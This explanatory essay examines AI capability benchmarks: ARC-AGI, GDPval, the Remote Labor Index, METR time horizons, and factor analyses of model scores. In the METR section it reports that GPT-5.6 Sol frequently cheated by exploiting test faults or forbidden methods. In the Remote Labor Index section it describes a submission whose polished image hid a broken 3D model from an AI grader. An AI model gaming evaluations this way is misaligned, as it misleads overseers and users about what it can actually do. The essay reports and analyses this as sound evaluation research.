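Language models did even worse at first. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o scored only 5%, even though developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. The best prize-winning entry in a 2024 contest reached 53.5% with a model that adapted itself to each puzzle before answering.

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 non-public tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the test and its contests, puts the cost at $26 and $4,560 per task in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), using prices OpenAI set later. Paying a person costs about $5 per task. Chollet and colleagues elsewhere estimate the model's costs at $200 and $20,000, so these figures are very uncertain.

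ARC Prize called the result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, because enlarging the older models had not come close to it. It speculated that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning. It wrote that passing the test "does not equate to achieving AGI". Even with the larger amount of computation, o3 had failed about 9% of a set of public tasks, some of them very easy for people. Early trials suggested that o3 might score below 30% on the next version of the test.

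OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, which the rules allowed because those tasks exist for training. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, but that score didn't show this either because, as ARC Prize later explained, the released o3 was a different model.

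### The second version

ARC Prize released the second version in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. In one puzzle, the solver must cut the grid down to a framed area, resize some coloured shapes and fit each into a hole of the same shape. The designers also tried to leave out puzzles that brute-force search could solve.

The test's designers tried candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved. People succeeded on 66% of the test grids they attempted, so "easy for humans" means that some ordinary people can solve each puzzle, not that everyone can.

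The released o3 scored 3.0%, which Chollet and colleagues regard as indistinguishable from noise. The best entry in that year's contest got 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and 97.5% on the first version, The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey covering all three versions, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by more than a thousandfold.

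### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished every level.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains the scoring. For each level, it compares the model's number of moves with the median for the people who finished. In a game with five levels, where S₁ is the score on the first level and so on:

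```
level score  =  (human moves / model's moves)²     (0 if the model doesn't finish)
game score   =  (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + 3×S₃ + 4×S₄ + 5×S₅) / 15
```

The ratio is capped at 1.15, and the game score is also capped. Thinking doesn't lower the score, since only moves in the game count.

These scores aren't the share of games solved. A model that finished every level but took twice as many moves as a person would score 25%. One that matched people on the first three levels of each game but never finished the fourth would score 6/15, or 40%. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, the blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, misread the score as meaning that it solved fewer than one game in ten.

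ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that each game was solved by some people. But OpenAI has estimated from the official game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

At ARC-AGI-3's launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, using an earlier version of the scoring.) ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In replays, models identified what a key had just done but could not turn this into a general rule, or mistook the game for a familiar one. Some finished a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

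### What the harness lets a model remember

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives another possible reason for that failure to learn. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work out again why it had made each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

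OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Opus 5's official 30.2%. But official scores come from 55 private games that are harder than the public ones, so the comparison does not show which model was better.

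Chollet replied that a harness built for the benchmark was off limits, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if testers reported the settings and the cost. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the private games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
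|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. Memory affected scores far more than the reasoning setting did. The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% cost about $475 and $342 a game, respectively. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

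ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score because the interface is the same for all providers, so it should be compared with Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including one by the news site TNW, which corrected itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The 99.9% is still a fair measure of how well the system performs with the features it normally has. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and OpenAI did not design these features for the games. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need more exploration than people even after the models could solve the games. On 28 October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two scores.

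OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling and, according to TNW, used the score to declare an AGI era. ARC Prize agreed that Astra had matched people on its measure and called this a major milestone, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with.

In 2024, ARC Prize said that AGI would arrive when nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves, neither of which is easy for ordinary people. It may be running out of easy puzzles that work on a screen, though it has not said so.

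### New problems or a familiar format

Scores fell sharply whenever ARC Prize changed the test:

| System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning program from 2020 | 17.0% | 1.6% | – |
| o3, medium setting (2025) | 53.0% | 3.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | over 90% | over 90% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

Scores may have fallen because developers' methods suited each format and stopped working when it changed. But the new versions were also harder. *ARC-AGI-3* says that people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and 300 on one from the second, so a system with a real but modest ability to handle new problems would have scored lower too. In addition, Sol was tested on the third version in a harness without memory that it normally has. The lower scores alone can't show which explanation is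 right.

There is better evidence that models had become familiar with the grids. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think on the second version, ARC Prize gave it grids of numbers without mentioning the test or any colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit the format without seeing any private puzzles. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the model then trains on the reasoning that worked. After the model has practised on millions of puzzles, a private test puzzle may closely resemble one of them. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it.

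Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that had trained only on ARC data, for about four hours on a single chip. With two guesses per task, it solved about 76% of the first version's public evaluation tasks and about 17% of the second version's. Specialised training can therefore produce a high score on the first version without general intelligence. Chollet gave every puzzle a new rule, hoping the test would measure learning, but developers can still train a model to be good at grid puzzles in particular. This doesn't mean that o3 got its similar score in the same way, since it could also do many other things.

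Astra's result on the games is harder to explain by familiarity. ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones, and checked new games against earlier ones to avoid repeating ideas. Astra's notes also suggest that it was figuring out the rules. It recorded where objects were and how they interacted, and planned moves in a shorthand it had made up for each game. Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after Sol's training data ended. That is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the example, and a sequel shares a lot with the original game.

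These cases show that models can handle some new games, but they don't show how much of the rise in ARC scores carries over to other tests. When researchers built a harness around a few of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. For the models themselves, the most direct comparison is Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other models, including Anthropic's own Fable 5, which it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

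Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that type of game, though the Witness results can't establish what Anthropic did. ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring also magnifies improvement, since halving the moves can quadruple a level's score. Still, if Opus 5 had become much better at learning unfamiliar games, it should have improved more on Witness.

A new type of test whose format nobody outside ARC Prize had seen could help to separate the two explanations. ARC Prize would test Astra with its normal memory features and compare its results with those of people seeing the test for the first time. Astra's score should be low again if its success on the games came mainly from practice with similar ones, but high from the start if it came from a general ability to learn. None of the three versions of ARC-AGI has provided this comparison, because ARC Prize published examples of each before today's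 leading models existed.

Developers could also adapt the two-copy experiment suggested for contest problems, giving one copy extra practice on grid puzzles and simple games. If the two copies then differed greatly on ARC-AGI-3 but not on other new problems, the training would have mostly taught the format. Outsiders can run a more limited check like the one in *PotARCin* (2026), which tests whether a model that solves one of the original puzzles can also use the same rule in closely related tasks, as a person who understood the rule usually could.

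## Benchmarks made of paid work and long tasks

Solving ARC-AGI's coloured grids is not paid work, so even a fair test of learning shows little about whether a system could do a particular job. Other researchers have built tests from work that people are paid to do. OpenAI, which made one of these tests, said that academic exams and coding contests often fall short of the tasks many people handle in their everyday work. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) built another from freelance projects. METR instead measured how long a task can be before a model usually fails at it.

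### GDPval

To choose the work for its *GDPval* benchmark, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Within each sector, it picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with important and frequent tasks given more weight. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

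Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, usually some files, and the product the professional made. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client from a price spreadsheet, following international standards, which the model has to look up. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

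To mark a model's work, OpenAI shows the request and the unlabelled products to another expert in the same occupation, who ranks them. Each comparison takes over an hour and gives the model a win, a tie or a loss. The headline score is usually the share of wins and ties, which is easy to misread. If a model were exactly as good as the professionals, it would win as often as it lost, so with a share t of ties its score would be:

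```
wins + ties  =  (1 − t)/2 + t  =  (1 + t)/2
```

With 14% ties, equal quality therefore gives a score of 57%, and a model at 50% is still slightly behind.

The best model in the 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, close to the professionals, but it lost more often than it won. OpenAI is also less likely to have tilted the test towards its own models, since a competitor's model came first. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins, 14% ties and 26% losses, so experts now clearly preferred the model's work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

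These scores partly reflect presentation. Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to check its documents, which raised its win rate by five points. The experts may also have recognised some models by their style, and Grok occasionally identified itself by name. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time.

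Patwardhan and colleagues argue that a win rate has no upper limit, because a stronger model could replace the human work as the standard of comparison. The benchmark would then still rank models usefully, but it would no longer show how they compare with people. Brand and Burnham add that some of the human work leaves little room for improvement, so nobody knows how high the rate can go. OpenAI did not include GDPval in the results it published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it reported other tests of professional work, such as AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4%.

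### The Remote Labor Index

Scale AI and CAIS published their benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, in the same month as the GDPval paper, and its first results suggested almost the opposite conclusion. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, most of whom they found through Upwork. Each of the 240 projects contains the brief, the files the freelancer needed and the finished work. Examples include animating a set of earbuds, arranging "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments and redesigning an apartment from its floor plans. The projects took 29 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5, and the typical price was $200.

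Three evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's. They decide whether the model's work satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects for which the majority answers yes. The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%.

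Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the AI systems' submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of their reliability than it seems, because almost every submission failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of submissions would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work gets better, and judging better work will be a harder test of their standard.

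The first results probably understated what the models could do. Brand and Burnham report that the models initially had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The developers later extended the time limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the poor setup cannot explain most of the failures.

Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which Import AI (2026) covered in early July, gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.) The models now had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Better software around the models therefore accounts for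 some of the increase since 2025, but it does not explain why Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same setup. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, however, because it costs more to run.

CAIS also tried using an AI agent as the marker. It adjusted the agent to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the agent then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score from human markers. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how this could happen. It included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was badly formed and had no textures. A marker has to open the 3D file and look around to notice this.

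### Why the two scores were so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by professionals | 240, mostly completed earlier for clients |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual product | Text and office documents | 3D models, video, design and audio |
| Success | Expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | Work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a client would accept it |
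| Best score, 2025 paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best score by July 2026 | 84.9% | 15.8% |

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval have standards of success that are more alike than they sound, because both count a tie with a professional as a success. The Remote Labor Index also requires that a client be willing to accept the work, whereas a GDPval expert can prefer the model's work even if both products are poor. This must make some difference to the results, but nobody has graded the same work under both standards to measure it.

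The evidence that project size explains the difference in scores is weak. When CAIS grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken people, the models did as well on the long ones as on the short ones, or slightly better. Brand and Burnham also discuss APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks that take experts about two hours. The best model scored 30% on it in February 2026, far below the 74% scored on GDPval, whose tasks take more than three times as long. APEX-Agents is marked differently and its makers tuned the tasks to be hard for models, but the comparison is still evidence against length being the main cause.

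Reviewers disagree about how fully the tasks are specified. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts GDPval's detailed instructions with the underspecified briefs that freelancers receive. Brand and Burnham say that both benchmarks supply all the necessary information. They could both be right, because a brief for an advertisement can include every file and fact the designer needs without describing what would make the result look professional. Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed marking schemes were often inadequate because a design could meet every listed requirement and still be poor. Patwardhan and colleagues report that removing some of the context from GDPval tasks made models do worse, so clear instructions do help.

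The kind of product probably matters most. Evaluators of the Remote Labor Index must be able to judge the work by looking or listening, so the benchmark includes a lot of animation, 3D design and video but no back-end programming. GDPval mostly consists of research and writing tasks. Models have long been better at text than at operating a 3D design program and checking the result by eye, and many of the 2025 failures happened because the agents could not check their own audiovisual work. The models' successes with reports and charts on the Remote Labor Index also fit this explanation.

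Whether the difference has narrowed depends on how one measures it. The best scores were 45 points apart in 2025 and 69 points apart by July 2026. But the higher score was 19 times the lower one in 2025 and only about five times in 2026. Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so it may be fairer to compare the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures:

```
2025:  (47.6/52.4) / (2.5/97.5)   ≈  35
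2026:  (84.9/15.1) / (15.8/84.2)  ≈  30
```

On this measure, scores on the two benchmarks have risen at nearly the same pace. The leading models used to produce almost no acceptable freelance projects, and now about one in six is acceptable. Their office documents used to be slightly worse than a professional's and are now usually preferred.

### METR's time horizon

METR wanted a measure that would stay meaningful after models saturated any one benchmark, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a task takes a person. METR timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks ranging from very short ones to research problems lasting hours, then ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes,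 and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

An 11-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work for 11 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. The model may finish such a task in minutes. The human times come from people who knew the field but had no background in the particular task, according to *BRIDGE* (2026). Someone who had worked on the same code for years might finish a four-hour task on METR's scale in an hour.

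METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is:

```
P(success)   =  1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
80% horizon  =  h / 4^(1/b)
```

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Setting the chance to 0.8 gives the second line. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two figures imply a very gradual slope, with b at about 0.58. A model with this curve would succeed on 91% of tasks that take a person five minutes, 71% of those that take an hour and 22% of those that take 40 hours.

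Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the risk of failure adding up over a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, which would make the 80% horizon about 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, close to the 18 minutes this ratio predicts. For Opus 4.5, the ratio predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the actual 27.

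Opus 4.5 must therefore have failed at many fairly short tasks for reasons mostly unrelated to their length. Models have trouble with some tasks that take people moments, such as simple spatial reasoning, and can quickly do others that would take people a very long time. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about five times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but its 80% horizon was only about a third longer. METR corrected its method in March 2026, between the dates of these two sets of figures, but the correction changed recent values by 20% at most. Someone who needs a model to be right four times out of five would have seen much less progress than the headline trend suggests.

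Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises for longer ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. 80% horizons of 20 or 27 minutes are also hard to estimate precisely, because where difficulty is nearly constant, a small change in the success rate changes the estimated horizon a lot.

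Long horizons have a similar problem. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, and it has too few long ones. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks and its success curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's. If it passes five, its estimated horizon is 16 hours. If it passes six, the estimate is 32 hours, and if it passes seven, 68 hours. The real calculation uses all the tasks, which makes the estimate somewhat steadier, but a couple of results on long tasks can still shift it by days.

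### One rule and three horizons

A month later, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the estimate depended mainly on how it treated cheating. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
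|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, entirely because of a decision about scoring. If horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimated in June 2026, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

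METR's usual rule makes sense for anyone who wants to rely on the model, because a trick is not the working program they asked for. The rule may underestimate ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat. Counting the tricks as successes mostly measures how many exploitable flaws the tests have. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends to more than a year of continuous work.

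METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also suspects that the rate of cheating depends on how the prompts and instructions are worded, so a different prompt might have changed the result. People who quote only the 11.3-hour figure are choosing a defensible rule, but they should state the rule and the interval with it.

METR's method may also not work outside software. CAIS chose not to calculate time horizons for its freelance projects because the models did no worse on the long ones. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

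### Work that the benchmarks leave out

All three designs give the model a task that somebody has already defined. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real jobs, figuring out the full context and what to work on often takes effort. GDPval has no conversations with colleagues or clients and excludes work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, private personal data or a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that requires a client or a team. METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, but its study of merged code showed that automatic scoring can pass work that maintainers would reject.

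The work also ends when the model hands in its files. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. An employee who does that job tracks the site's ranking for months and, if the first idea fails, has to explain why to the people who paid for it. Some projects in the index took freelancers more than 100 hours, but they don't test whether a system would notice months later that one of its decisions was wrong.

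None of the headline scores reflects how serious an error is. Two models might each lose 15% of their GDPval comparisons, one because its slides look untidy and the other because it quoted the wrong prices. They would have the same score, though the second model's mistakes could lose a company a lot of money. The severity of the worst mistakes matters more as people check less of the work.

People who build and study these tests disagree about what a perfect score would show. Mazeika and colleagues say that a system with a 100% automation rate might still do worse than people at the kinds of work their benchmark excludes. They also argue that a system able to automate all current remote work, without having been fitted too closely to it, would probably share many of people's general cognitive skills and could take on new jobs. This is a stronger version of the coding-interview argument because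 it starts from a wide variety of work instead of one test. It depends heavily on the condition about fitting. Keeping 230 of the 240 projects private helps to enforce that condition, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar freelance projects.

Brand and Burnham expect less. They compare these benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which covers a narrow part of a programmer's job. They think AI systems with very high scores would change office work in roughly the way coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time producing documents and designs and more time planning, delegating and checking the results.

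## Whether one general ability lies behind many scores

The best scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index were far apart, but both rose over the same months. Scores on different tests usually rise together, and a model that beats others at mathematics problems tends to beat them at history questions, computer code and reading comprehension too. Someone who sees one high score and expects more is therefore often right, which is the best reason to doubt that the coding-interview argument is a fallacy. Interviews work on people because people who are good at one skill tend to be good at others. If the same is true of language models, there is some support for premise 3 of the argument, that whatever makes the interview a good predictor in people also holds for a machine.

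People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor explained this pattern. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of his work, can also be used on language models' scores.

### Factor analysis with four tests

Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations. The table below is a small excerpt from one in Ilić and Gignac (2023), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, a study of 591 models and 12 tests. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems. The mathematics test combines statistics, algebra and econometrics, and the health test covers subjects such as genetics and clinical knowledge. WinoGrande is the pronoun test that followed the Winograd schemas.

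| | GSM8K | Mathematics | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.80 | | |
| Health | 0.75 | 0.86 | |
| WinoGrande | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Could one unobserved quantity, a factor, produce all six numbers? Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If two tests have nothing in common except the factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Call the loadings of GSM8K, mathematics and health a, b and c:

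```
a × b = 0.80        a × c = 0.75        b × c = 0.86

a  =  √(0.80 × 0.75 / 0.86)  ≈  0.84
b  =  0.80 / a               ≈  0.96
c  =  0.75 / a               ≈  0.90
```

The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor explains, so here the factor explains about 92% of the variation in mathematics scores.

One factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations among three tests, so checking whether one factor is enough requires a fourth test. Here the fourth is WinoGrande, which needs a loading of about 0.83 to match its correlation of 0.69 with GSM8K. The factor then predicts a correlation of 0.74 between WinoGrande and the health test, but the observed correlation is 0.90. Those two tests must share something else, perhaps a reliance on reading, which an analyst could represent with a second factor. In practice, software fits all the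 loadings at once, but the analyst still needs a rule for when to stop adding factors, because every extra factor will fit some of the noise.

### One factor or several

Ilić and Gignac found that models' scores on the 12 tests were all positively correlated with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. By this measure, models' abilities are more closely related than people's. In people, the average correlation is usually between 0.45 and 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40–50% of the variation.

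Part of the difference comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The selection of tests was also narrow, with no test of spatial ability, for example. But even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so these two explanations probably don't explain the whole difference. Many of the models were also related, since developers often make new models by adjusting or merging old ones. Ilić and Gignac removed the most obvious near-copies.

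Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found that three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores among an earlier group of 29 models on 27 tasks. They labelled the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). With so few models, the statistical fit was poor, but a second method grouped the tasks in much the same way.

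One of their results is hard to reconcile with a single general ability. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. If one general ability determined both, models that were better at one should also have been better at the other.

The number of factors found also depends on the analyst's rule for when to stop adding them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu used a stricter rule on different data and found one.

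The research institute Epoch AI assumes a single dimension from the start in its Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores:

```
expected score  =  1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))
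```

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 0 and 2 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 1 should score 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 3 should score 95% and 73%. Once enough models have taken both benchmarks to show which is harder, Epoch can compare two models that have never taken the same test. The index can therefore keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate. Epoch gives GPT-5 a value of 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167, but the units are arbitrary, so this doesn't mean Astra is 11% more capable.

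The index summarizes progress well but is poor evidence that a general ability exists, because the formula gives every model a single number whatever the pattern of its scores. A model that is excellent at mathematics and bad at writing could get the same number as one with the opposite strengths.

### Budgets, training data and size

Strong correlations can also arise without any general ability. For example, companies might train models in ten unrelated skills, where money spent on one skill does not improve the others, and richer companies might spend more on all ten. If a company's budget accounts for 73% of the variation in each score and luck accounts for the rest, every pair of scores will correlate at 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found. The budget would then appear in a factor analysis as one very strong factor.

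Training data could have a similar effect. A larger collection of internet text contains more medicine, history and computer code, so a model trained on it may improve at all three separately. The larger collection probably also contains more leaked test questions.

A model's size, meaning its number of adjustable parameters, is easier to check. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and the general factor, with most of the improvement coming below about 10 billion parameters. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 publicly available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between the parts was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score that each model's size would predict.

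Model size therefore explains some of the pattern but leaves most of it unexplained. Size is a crude measure, since two models of the same size can have very different training. Even if scores tracked size perfectly, a general ability could still lie behind them, because making a network larger may be one way to increase that ability.

Kearns thought that ordinary factor analysis mistakes size for a capability. He proposed a "structured capabilities model", which puts size into the calculation explicitly:

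```
capability  =  weight × log(size)  +  whatever size doesn't explain
score       =  sum of (loading × capability)  +  error specific to the test
```

Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship, because a score can't fall much below the level of guessing or rise above 100%. Ordinary factor analysis had produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. The new model produced three large factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concluded that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by size.

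His own results suggest that the dominant factor broke up because he allowed for the S-shape, not because he added size. When he used the transformed scores without size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. Adding size did improve two statistics that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, so it belongs in the calculation, but this doesn't show that the general factor was only size.

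Kearns then tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a part he had left out. He left out each of the 19 parts in turn and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80% of models on the missing part to learn how its scores depended on those capabilities, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for an earlier method by Ruan and colleagues that also uses the other scores, and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone.

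His advantage over the earlier method could easily be luck, since the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64) and about 70% of it came from a single part of the benchmark. The comparison with model size is more informative. Both methods that used the other scores predicted scores better than size did on all 19 parts, so results on some tasks contain information about others that size doesn't provide. However, all 19 parts are multiple-choice puzzles from the same collection, and predicting one from the rest is much easier than predicting how a model would do at a job.

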